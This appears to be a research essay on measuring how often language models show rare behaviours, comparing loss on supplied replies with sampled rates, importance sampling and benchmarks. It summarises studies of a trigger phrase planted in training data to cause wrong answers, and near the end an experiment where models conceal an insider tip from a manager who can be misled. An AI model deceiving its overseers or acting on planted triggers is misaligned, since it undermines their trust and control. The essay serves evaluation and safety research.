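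A margin also doesn't show where the rest of the probability goes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to widen the margin between a preferred and a rejected reply. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that both replies can become less probable while the margin grows. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

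An evaluator who looked only at the margins would have thought the training was succeeding. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues for judging such training by win rate instead, which is how often a model's replies are better than a competitor's. It proves that a form of win rate is the only evaluation consistent with both the preferences and how common the replies are.

### Averages per token and mislabelled examples

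Many researchers report loss per token. Dividing the total loss on all examples by the total number of tokens rescales the three terms by the same constant, so models that share a tokenizer still rank in the same order. But dividing each reply's loss by its own length before averaging gives the replies different weights, so the result no longer splits into a rate, an entropy and a divergence.

Dividing loss by reply length can change which model has the lower average. Suppose two example replies are 2 and 20 tokens long. One model has losses of 2 and 30 nats on them, and another has 6 and 20. The second model has the lower average loss per reply, 13 nats against 16. If we divide each loss by the length of the reply before averaging, the first model has the lower average, 1.25 nats per token against 2.00.

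Low per-token loss also doesn't guarantee a minimum behaviour rate. In the earlier example, "Yes, that's right." had a loss of 0.66 nats per token, which would imply a rate of at least 52%, but the probability of the reply was only 3.6%. Chen and colleagues add that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

Averaging the loss over many tokens can also obscure the few that show the behaviour. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some of which they had altered so that a trigger phrase led to a wrong answer in certain contexts. They used several attribution methods to find the altered examples, and scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random selection gave 0.105. TracIn, one of these methods, scored 0.481 when it used the average loss over the whole response to measure the behaviour, and 0.872 when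 it used the logit of the answer token. Removing the 10% of examples it ranked highest using the answer logit reduced the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

Another method was better at finding examples with mismatched explanations when it used the loss on the explanation (a score of 0.596) than when it used the margin between answers (0.242). Loss can therefore work well if it covers the tokens in which the behaviour appears, but this requires knowing which tokens those are.

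Kowal and colleagues raise the more basic objection that one supplied reply can't represent the many forms a sycophantic reply might take. In one of their examples, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity verification and free speech laws. Loss-based attribution picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Replacing the loss with the model's activation along a direction associated with the trait identified the harmful data better in all their experiments with deliberately corrupted datasets. On a real dataset of conversations, though, the activation-based method did slightly worse than the loss-based one when they kept only a very small share of the data.

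The decomposition also works only if every example shows the behaviour. If a reply lies outside S, the behaviour posterior gives it zero probability, so the mismatch is infinite even though the loss is finite. An evaluator can apply the decomposition separately to the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples, using −ln(1 − p(S)) as the rarity term for the mislabelled ones.

If 20% of the examples are mislabelled, an increase in the behaviour rate from 1% to 10% lowers the loss by 1.82 nats instead of 2.30. The mislabelled replies also have their own mismatch, which can differ between models. Above a behaviour rate of 80%, further increases raise the combined rarity term, because the model becomes less likely to write anything like the mislabelled replies.

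### Good likelihood with bad samples

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) described an extreme version of this problem for image models. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, they showed that average log-likelihood and the quality of generated images are largely independent when the data has many dimensions. They credit their main example to van den Oord and Dambre.

Take a good model g and a bad model b that produces only noise. Combine them into a mixture that uses g for 1% of its outputs and b for the other 99%. For any image y,

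ln [0.01 g(y) + 0.99 b(y)] ≥ ln [0.01 g(y)] = ln g(y) − ln 100.

Although 99% of the mixture's output is noise, its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below the good model's. Even for 32-by-32-pixel images, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.61 nats hardly affects the ranking.

The same arithmetic applies to text. If the good model has a loss of 200 nats on a 100-token reply, the mixture has a loss of at most 204.61, or 2.05 nats per token instead of 2.00. Another good model with a loss of 2.10 per token would rank below the mixture. If g always agrees with false claims and b never does, the mixture agrees 1% of the time, and its loss on sycophantic examples is exactly −ln 0.01 (about 4.61) nats higher than g's. This increase comes entirely from the rarity term, and the mismatch doesn't change.

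Theis and colleagues also explain that such a mixture could still be useful because, given part of an image that only the good model would plausibly produce, it fills in the rest almost exactly as the good model would. In the sycophancy example, the mixture's 4.61 nats of extra loss fall on the opening words, where agreement is improbable. Once the supplied text makes clear that the reply agrees, the mixture predicts the remaining words as well as the fully sycophantic model does. Loss on a long supplied reply therefore mostly measures how well a model continues to agree, rather than how likely it is to start.

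Conversely, a model that simply reproduces stored training images generates convincing samples but has very poor likelihood on new images. For language models, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a confident but wrong model can have better perplexity than a more accurate but less confident one.

These constructions prove that likelihood and sample quality can diverge, but they don't show how often they do in practice, and nobody would deliberately build the mixture. Theis and colleagues mention an experiment in which models with better likelihood produced samples that fooled people more often, though the images were small patches and all the models had the same training objective.

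### When loss tracks the behaviour rate

For a fixed set of examples, the change in loss is the change in the rarity term plus the change in the mismatch. If the mismatch stays constant, the loss tracks the behaviour rate exactly, and a fall of 0.69 nats means the rate has doubled. A constant mismatch is most plausible for small changes to a single model, or to closely related models, that affect whether the behaviour occurs but not the form it takes.

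The evidence on rankings fits this. Lee and colleagues found that likelihood tracked translation quality within a model family but not between families. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that during preference training, the share of pairs a model ranked correctly rose and fell with its win rate while the model was still close to its starting point, but the two became anti-correlated once it had moved too far away. A change in style is a likely explanation, but it isn't established because neither study measured mismatch directly.

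We can't expect the mismatch to stay constant when a model is trained on the examples themselves, because it learns their wording as well as the behaviour. If a model shows the behaviour 10% of the time before training, making it do so every time would lower the loss by only 2.3 nats per reply. If the loss falls by 20 nats per reply, at least 17.7 nats must come from a closer match to the examples.

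This is less of a problem for a training objective than for a measurement. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the examples, and a model that does so always shows the behaviour. Above that minimum, however, the loss doesn't measure how much of the model's improvement comes from matching the examples' style.

Low loss on the training format is also weak evidence of how far a trained behaviour will spread. Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions in four formats: as the model's own replies, as another person's thoughts, as entries in a thought record and as examples on a therapy worksheet. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss on held-out examples fell by similar amounts in all four, between 1.50 and 1.70. But the share of questionnaire choices that matched the trained belief rose by 22.0 percentage points with the model's own replies and by only 11.2 with the worksheet.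 Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet format best, but that format produced the smallest shift. The questionnaire is also likelihood-based, so these results show that two likelihood-based measures can disagree.

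## Should the examples come from the model itself or from elsewhere?

Off-policy example responses, such as replies written by people, can be the same for every model, but a model's loss on them depends on its style as well as its behaviour. On-policy examples, sampled from the model being measured, remove the mismatch in style but give each model a different test set. For most purposes, a better option is to fix the prompts and let each model write its own responses.

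### What each source does to the loss

If the examples are the model's own, their distribution is the behaviour posterior, and the mismatch term in the loss is zero. What remains is

expected loss = −ln p(S) + H(p_S),

where H(p_S) measures how varied the model's own examples are. Entropy cancels when all models share the same examples, but here it differs between models. Suppose two models each agree that Sydney is the capital in 10% of their replies. One always writes "Yes.", so its loss is 2.30 nats. The other spreads its agreement evenly over 1,000 different replies, which adds ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, for a total of 9.21. The loss would suggest that the second model is far less sycophantic, although both agree equally often.

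The evaluator doesn't need this loss to estimate how often the model shows the behaviour. To collect on-policy examples, the evaluator samples responses from the model and judges which ones show the behaviour, and the share that do is already an estimate of the rate.

Having one of the models under comparison write the examples for all of them gives that model an advantage. Suppose models A and B both agree 10% of the time. When A agrees, it writes "Yes." in 90% of cases and "That's right." in 10%, and B does the reverse. On examples from A, the average loss is 2.63 nats for A and 4.39 for B. An evaluator who attributed this gap to how often the models agree would conclude that A agrees almost six times as often as B. Examples from a third source avoid this bias, but a model trained on similar text will still tend to have a lower loss on them.

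### A bound on the gap

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) gives a bound on how far results on fixed responses can differ from results on the model's own responses. The paper is mostly philosophical. It argues that general principles such as "be helpful" don't settle what to do in particular cases, so we can see how a model applies them only by reading what it writes. For example, we can't tell from a dataset with two finished answers to each question whether the model would have asked for clarification.

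The bound concerns a penalty between 0 and L for each response, such as 1 for agreeing with a false claim and 0 otherwise. The on-policy risk is the average penalty on the model's own responses, and the off-policy risk is the average penalty on fixed responses to the same prompts. Then

|on-policy risk − off-policy risk| ≤ 2L × TV.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of responses. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no responses in common.

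The bound is correct but twice as large as it needs to be. With a penalty of 0 or 1, each risk is the share of responses that agree, and by the definition of TV the two shares can't differ by more than TV. For any other penalty between 0 and L, subtracting L/2 from the penalty doesn't change the gap between the risks. The new penalty lies between −L/2 and L/2, so Razeghi's argument gives a bound of L × TV. The paper's proof that the factor of 2 is necessary in the worst case applies to penalties that range from −L to L. For penalties between 0 and L, the published bound is uninformative once TV reaches 0.5, because the two risks can never differ by more than L.

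Even the tighter bound rarely helps with full responses. Two sources almost never produce the same page of text, so TV will usually be close to 1, even if both sources agree with false claims equally often.

A more basic problem is that the off-policy risk doesn't depend on the model, although the paper writes it as a function of the model's parameters. If a dataset contains one sycophantic and one honest answer to each question, the average penalty is 0.5 whichever model we evaluate. The risk is therefore not a likelihood-based measure, and the bound doesn't limit how far a model's loss on fixed answers, or its ranking of them, can depart from its behaviour.

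The bound is more useful for reusing labelled responses from a slightly earlier version of the same model. If TV between the versions is 0.03, their behaviour rates differ by at most three percentage points. An evaluator with access to both versions' probabilities can estimate TV from the old responses alone. The estimate is the average of 1 − p_new(y)/p_old(y), with negative values counted as zero. The bound is too loose for rare behaviour, since a TV of 0.03 would allow an increase from 0.01% to about 3%.

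### Ranking supplied answers and winning with written ones

Preference training offers a practical test of whether the likelihood a model assigns to supplied answers tracks what it writes. The off-policy measure is ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. The on-policy measure is win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's own answer to a competitor's.

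Most of the tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of preference data, all four models they compared scored below 50% when ranking answers by total probability. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability, but correcting for length raised the scores to only slightly above 50%.

Part of the reason is that direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewards changes relative to the starting model. If the starting model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats and training reduces this to 15, the training objective improves but the ranking is still wrong. In one training run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest.

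Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy tracks win rate only near the starting model. As training moved the model further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. This finding comes from one small base model, Pythia 2.8B, and one dataset, with GPT-4 judging 500 of the model's responses. But the result makes sense, because the supplied answers don't change during training and so can become less and less representative of what the model writes.

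*Preference learning made easy* supports win rate with a more general argument. It sets two conditions for any score based on preference data. First, when a model always gives one answer and its competitor always gives another, the model's score must rise with the probability that raters prefer its answer. Second, answers must count in proportion to how often the model gives them. For example, if a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times A's plus 0.7 times B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors. Only win rate meets both conditions, apart from variants that apply some increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

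Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it counts every supplied pair equally, including pairs of answers the model would hardly ever write. Log-likelihood also fails it. The mixture model described by Theis and colleagues produces noise 99% of the time and samples from a good model the rest of the time. Its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below the good model's, although its win rate would be almost the same as that of pure noise. A behaviour rate meets the condition because a mixture's rate is the weighted average of its components' rates.

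The proof relies mainly on the second condition, and anyone who accepts that condition has already agreed that frequency is what matters. That seems right if the aim is to predict what users will see. However, win rate depends on the choice of competitor and judge, and it is hard to optimise. In the paper's experiments, a method that trains directly on win rate did considerably worse than the theory predicted. The paper therefore recommends using win rate to choose among saved versions of a model, even when the training objective is something else.

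Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, provide a newer comparison of the two kinds of measure. They trained base models with two versions of a new method, f-RPO, and with two existing methods. For the likelihood-based measure, each trained model ranked five supplied answers by log-probability per token, and the researchers correlated this ranking with one from a reward model, which scores answers for quality. Other models had written the answers, so they were off-policy for every model in the test. For the generation-based measure, a judge compared each trained model's replies to 805 instructions with those of its own base model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

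| Training method | Correlation with the target ranking | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.154 | 70.1% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 81.2% |
| PL-DPO | 0.047 | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 0.039 | 58.8% |

Both versions of f-RPO do better than the existing methods on both measures, but the measures disagree about which version is better and which existing method is better. The order of the two existing methods is probably noise, because the difference between their correlations is too small to detect given the standard errors. The reversal between the two versions of f-RPO looks real, because their correlations are about three standard errors apart and a gap of 11 points in win rate is large for 805 instructions. However, the study reports no variation between training runs for win rates.

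The size of the improvement also looks very different on the two measures. The reverse-KL version ranked the best of the five supplied answers first in 27.3% of cases, compared with 20.3% for the base model and 20% by chance. Its own replies beat the base model's 70.1% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the supplied answers might have thought that training had achieved little.

Off-policy answers can still help estimate a win rate if the evaluator uses their labels instead of their likelihoods. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses logged preference data to estimate the win rate of a system that samples several answers and keeps the best. This works only if the data cover the kinds of answers the system would give. Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour from another source of text has the same coverage problem.

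### When the behaviour doesn't appear in the sample

If a behaviour has rate p, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. An evaluator who finds no cases can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate, which is 3% after 100 responses and 0.3% after 1,000. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 responses without a case. If the judge misses half of all cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

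Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that small samples can miss many of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. The two models therefore looked equally safe with greedy decoding, but differed by about 10 percentage points after repeated sampling.

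Judge errors may explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the model never responded harmfully.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a rare behaviour's rate from far fewer responses, and it uses generation and likelihood together. The evaluator samples from a different source, called the proposal, that shows the behaviour more often. A judge labels the responses, and each case receives a weight that corrects for how much more or less often the proposal writes it than the model does. With p(y) as the model's probability of a response and q(y) as the proposal's,

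p(S) = E_q[1{y in S} p(y)/q(y)].

E_q is the average over responses from the proposal, and 1{y in S} is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average weights each response by q(y), which cancels the q(y) in the denominator and leaves the sum of p(y) over S.

Suppose a model agrees about Sydney in one reply in 1,000. It writes "Yes." with probability 0.0006 and "Correct!" with probability 0.0004. A system prompt that encourages agreement raises these to 0.6 and 0.2. Each "Yes." from the prompted model has a weight of 0.0006/0.6 = 0.001, and each "Correct!" has a weight of 0.0004/0.2 = 0.002. In 100 replies from the prompted model, we would expect about 60 "Yes." replies and 20 "Correct!" replies, so the estimate is (60 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.002)/100 = 0.001, which is the true rate. A sample of 100 replies without the system prompt would usually contain no agreement.

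The method fails when the proposal rarely or never produces some of the cases that the model produces. If the prompted model never writes "Correct!", the estimate settles at 0.0006 however many replies we sample, and we can't tell from the results that 0.0004 is missing. If it writes "Correct!" once in 1,000 replies, a sample of 100 will usually miss it and the estimate will again be about 0.0006. But in about one run in ten, the word appears with a weight of 0.4, which pushes the estimate above 0.004. The estimate is therefore right on average over many runs but too low in most of them.

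The ideal proposal is the behaviour posterior, the model's own distribution over responses that show the behaviour. Every weight would then equal p(S), so one response would be enough. But sampling from it directly is usually impractical, and calculating the weights requires already knowing p(S).

Angell and colleagues approximated the posterior by steering the model's activations towards the behaviour. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could mix the steered and original models' next-token probabilities and switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then used 1,000 responses per request. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. In a separate test of sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading but harmless prompts for each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct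 sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer in these models.

The comparison with direct sampling can't validate the smallest published estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, because 10,000 responses provide little information about rates much below one in 10,000. When importance sampling fails, it tends to underestimate, so these figures could be far too low.

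The evaluator also needs the original model's probability for text that the proposal generated, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Steering requires access to the model's internal activations as well.

### How close can a substitute get?

Examples from the same model under a different system prompt are easy to collect and may seem close to on-policy. PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce released in 2026, tests how closely such examples match those the model produces without help.

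They sampled 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 user prompts, one billion in total. A text-matching rule labelled every response for seven behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using a Chinese character. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The sample was large enough to include hundreds of model-generated examples for even the rarest tasks.

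The benchmark compares methods for producing more cases, such as writing system prompts, steering, and fine-tuning on the model's own cases. One score is the mismatch term in the loss, KL(q_S ‖ p_S), where q_S is the distribution of cases a method produces. It is large when those cases are unrealistic. The other score, KL(p_S ‖ q_S), is large when the method fails to cover the model's own cases. The benchmark also counts the inferences each method uses, where generating or scoring one response is one inference.

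Prompting and steering took little compute but stopped improving much after about 100,000 inferences. Fine-tuning kept improving, but on average it matched them only after about a million. At about 500,000 inferences, fine-tuning averaged 17.2 nats for mismatch and 10.0 for coverage across all 21 tasks.

The PosteriorBench figures in the previous section come from a single task, the one about "get sandbagged". The fine-tuned model for that task took 3.7 million inferences to build, compared with 19,000 for the prompt and 33,000 for steering. The next table gives the mismatch in that task and four others. Each figure is from one run, with the best automatic method for choosing a prompt and the largest budget for fine-tuning.

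| Behaviour and subject of the prompt | Behaviour rate | Mismatch with a system prompt (nats) | Mismatch after fine-tuning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash, book review | 2.5% | 16.0 | 0.3 |
| Goblins, book review | 0.011% | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Swearing, "get sandbagged" | 0.0056% | 25.2 | 4.3 |
| ChatGPT, social networking tools | 0.0051% | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Swearing, video game characters | 0.0018% | 18.7 | 6.6 |

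The mismatch for prompting is largest on the swearing task about "get sandbagged", but it is also large on the other four. Even a mismatch of 8.6 nats would outweigh a 5,000-fold difference in behaviour rate. Examples from a prompted copy of a model are therefore a poor basis for a loss-based measure, even though the copy has the same weights.

Examples from elsewhere can also be poor for estimating a rate. Xun and colleagues explain that importance sampling needs roughly e to the power of KL(p_S ‖ q_S) responses, divided by the share of the proposal's responses that show the behaviour. For the prompted model in the "get sandbagged" task, the KL divergence is 25.1 and the share is 28%, so it needs about 280 billion responses. Direct sampling would be far more efficient, since it finds a case about once in 18,000 responses. For the fine-tuned model, with a KL divergence of 3.1 and a share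 of 18%, about 120 responses would be enough.

They also tested this by estimating the rate in every task from 960 responses. Estimates from the best prompt-based methods were off by 3 to 4.5 nats on average, or a factor of 20 to 90, while those from fine-tuning at its largest budget were off by a factor of about four. Proposals that needed more than 960 responses according to the formula mostly gave estimates that were too low.

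Fine-tuning is also a wasteful way to estimate the rate, because the evaluator first has to find the model's own cases by direct sampling, and counting them already gives the rate. At about four million inferences, the median task supplied 1,221 cases for fine-tuning. A count that large has a standard error of about 3%, so it is far more accurate than an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four. A fine-tuned proposal may still be useful for producing more realistic cases to read.

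These results are less encouraging than those of Angell and colleagues, probably because the behaviours differ. Whether a model complies with a harmful request may depend mostly on how the response opens, so a proposal can change the first few tokens and sample the rest from the original model. A mention of a goblin, by contrast, can appear anywhere in a response. On PosteriorBench, however, mixing in the original model improved both scores for every method that Xun and colleagues combined with it.

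The main benchmark covers only a very small model, responses of up to 50 tokens and behaviours that a text pattern can identify. Prompting and steering also produced large mismatches in a few tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. All the methods did worse on two behaviours that required a judge and had responses of up to 2,048 tokens, partly because the responses were longer.

### Which data to use

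To compare models, an evaluator can give them all the same prompts, let each write its own responses, and score all the responses with the same judge. This makes the results comparable without favouring any model's style. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to rare behaviours, such as extremely long replies, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They define a fixed distribution over prompts and search it in stages, each time keeping the prompts that led to the most severe responses and generating similar ones. If each of three stages keeps a tenth of the prompts, a response at least as severe as the final threshold has a probability of about 0.1³, or one in 1,000.

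The method doesn't need the tested model's probabilities, so it also works on commercial models, but it does need a graded measure of severity. The prompts are token sequences generated from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues say the resulting rates are for controlled comparison and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

The choice of prompts also matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated rate of harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. A comparison based on one wording per request could easily give a different result with another wording.

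If sampling from every model takes too much compute, loss on supplied examples can provide a first ranking, preferably of closely related models. The examples should come from a source other than the models being compared, and each should be paired with one that doesn't show the behaviour. The evaluator should then sample from a few of the models to check that the ranking holds.

A model's own earlier responses are a good choice for tracking it through training. The new version scores the old version's responses that show the behaviour. For a single prompt, the average of p_new(y)/p_old(y) over these responses estimates p_new(S)/p_old(S), where S is the set of all responses that show the behaviour. This ratio is the factor by which the behaviour rate has changed. The method is importance sampling with the old model as the proposal, and it requires no new text or labels.

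The drop in loss is the average of the logarithms of the same ratios. Suppose the old model agreed in 10% of its replies, saying "Yes." in 5% and "That's right." in 5%. The new model gives these replies probabilities of 16% and 4%, so it agrees 20% of the time. The ratios are 3.2 and 0.8, and their average is 2.0, which matches the doubling of the rate. The loss falls by 0.47 nats, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.6.

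The loss can only err in this direction, because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. A fall in loss on the model's own earlier examples therefore means that the behaviour has become more common by at least the corresponding factor, apart from sampling error. A rise in loss could mean that the behaviour has become rarer or that the model now expresses it differently. The evaluator should keep these examples out of the training data and collect new ones from time to time. Once the model has changed a lot, a few large ratios will dominate the average, and the old responses may not include new ways of showing the behaviour.

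To estimate a rate, the evaluator should start by sampling from the model under the conditions of interest and counting cases. If none of the n samples is a case, the upper limit on the rate is 3/n, and importance sampling may be worth trying if that limit is too high. The importance-sampling estimate may be unreliable if a few responses account for most of the total weight, but the weights can't reveal a kind of response that the proposal never produced. A second proposal, built differently, can help find such gaps. If it gives a much higher estimate and no single response dominates, the first proposal probably missed something.

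## Is a behaviour what a model favours or what it writes?

Both kinds of measure draw on the same distribution over replies, so researchers who disagree about which one captures a behaviour mostly disagree about which prompt to use and how to summarise the distribution. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on how much models' statements about themselves count as evidence, warns that a model may assign high probability to a sentence it would never produce. With plain sampling at temperature 1, this can happen only if the evaluator measures the probability with one prompt and samples replies with another.

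### Probabilities as a measure of knowledge

Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that probabilities are the better measure of a model's linguistic knowledge. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on four tasks. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between two last words (such as "The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or "interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each task, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the words or sentences with the models' answers to three versions of an explicit question.

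The direct measure did best in nearly every comparison, and the two measures correlated less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammar, since the model may only be bad at answering such questions. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion.

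However, Hu and Levy didn't sample any replies. They scored the questions by the probabilities of answers such as "Yes" or "1", so both of their measures are likelihood-based. The experiment shows that questions about a sentence can give different results from the sentence's own probability, but it is only indirect evidence about written answers.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, made a similar comparison using knowledge of everyday events and three models with 7 billion parameters. On pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability 71% to 82% of the time. When prompted instead, Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the four prompts. The instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 84% with one prompt and only 50% with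 another, compared with 73% using its sentence probabilities. Sentence probabilities were therefore more consistent than prompting, but not always more accurate.

Sentence probabilities work best for closely matched pairs, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why. They treat a sentence s as an attempt to express a message m, with g recording whether the attempt follows the grammar:

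P(s) = the sum over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m).

If two sentences express the same message, the probability of the message, P(m), is the same for both, and the difference in the sentences' probabilities mostly reflects grammar. If the messages differ, that difference can outweigh the grammar. A model may give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". The tested models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. When all the sentences were pooled, no score based on probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC above 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

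Two other studies fit this account. In *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), rare words made sentences much less probable but lowered accuracy on matched pairs by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in seven base models. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) examined statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", which have no matched partner. The probabilities that models assigned to these statements agreed less well with people's ratings than the models' answers did.

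The main objection to putting probabilities first is that users see the text a model writes. A high probability for the right answer after some other prompt doesn't help a user who gets a wrong one. Hu and Levy can accept this, because their claim is about linguistic knowledge. But we can't extend their argument to sycophancy, because a measure of a model's knowledge can show that the model has learned that a user's claim is false, but not that it agrees with the user anyway.

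### Asking a model about itself

If models could report their own probabilities, evaluators could ask for them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters could do this. For 1,048 sentence pairs, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences with its answers to eight versions of a question about which sentence was grammatical. Both measures were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly (Cohen's κ of about 0.25).

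The researchers then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage for grammar or word prediction, though they accept that other models or settings might give a different result. The answers reflect real information about language, but apparently no special access to the model's own probabilities. Models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked than when measured by probability, while the reverse was true of smaller models. The advantage that Hu and Levy found for probabilities may therefore be partly a feature of small or older models.

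Other evidence is more favourable to self-report. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models did. But they failed when the behaviour involved long responses, and they had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a later study in which models reported how heavily they weighed different attributes in their choices. These reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50, although training may simply have taught the models these facts about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair. The evidence doesn't yet justify replacing either measure of sycophancy with a question about how often the model would agree.

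### When chance picks the false answer

Sampling can produce a false answer even when the model ranks the true one first. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that such an answer is not evidence that the model preferred the falsehood. On this view, the order of the model's scores, rather than the sampled token, shows its preference.

Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a 20-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The models sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned the true one a higher probability. In another version, a random selector outside the model chose "Yes" or "No", and its choice was false about 53% of the time. A false answer can therefore appear in a transcript without the model's preferences having caused it.

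This is a good reason not to infer a preference from a single reply, but a weaker reason not to infer one from a rate. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 95% and the false one 5%. The false answer never ranks first, yet it will appear about 50,000 times in a million independent replies. Chance determines which replies contain it, but the model determines the 5% rate. Another model might give the false answer a probability of 0.1% and produce it about 1,000 times. Ranking gives these two models the same result, although it distinguishes a model that gives the false answer 49% from one that gives it 51%.

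Shkolnikov's later experiments measure the probability of an answer as well as its rank. In a stock-trading scenario, the model has received an insider tip and its manager asks about it. The probabilities of the concealing and truthful answers are rescaled to sum to 1. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the probability of the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. A shift like this matters even if the ranking stays the same. If the probability of concealment rose from 5% to 38%, the truthful answer would still rank first, but the change would be evidence that concealment depends on whether the manager can be misled.

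It is also unclear what counts as the favoured answer when the model writes freely. The most probable string may not have the most probable meaning. For example, "No" may be more probable than either of two replies that mean yes, but less probable than the two combined. Even when "Yes" and "No" were the only choices, the wording of the question had a large effect. For Gemma, the manager's ignorance raised concealment by 59 points when "No" was the concealing answer, but by only 8 points when "Yes" was.

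Reasoning makes the favoured answer depend on when the evaluator looks. Suppose that 60% of a model's reasoning texts lead it to give the true answer a probability of 99%, and the other 40% lead it to give the false answer 99%. Before any reasoning, the chance of a false final answer is

0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.402,

so the true answer is the more likely outcome. But nearly 99% of the false answers will rank first at the moment the model gives them. Chance played its part earlier, when the model sampled its reasoning. Shkolnikov faced a related problem, because about 87% of the reasoning texts in one experiment stated the answer before the final readout. That readout partly measured whether the models stayed consistent, so Shkolnikov also took it after cutting each text just before it committed to an answer.

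We could avoid both problems by calling a behaviour favoured if its rate p(S) over complete responses is above one half. This rate counts every wording and every line of reasoning. But a preference defined this way is just a behaviour rate with a cut-off, and for long responses the evaluator would have to estimate the rate by sampling.

### The written response as the behaviour

Others treat the behaviour as the distribution of responses a model gives in use. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting written answers. They argue that the probabilities of answer letters suited earlier models that followed instructions poorly, but suit instruction-tuned models less well.

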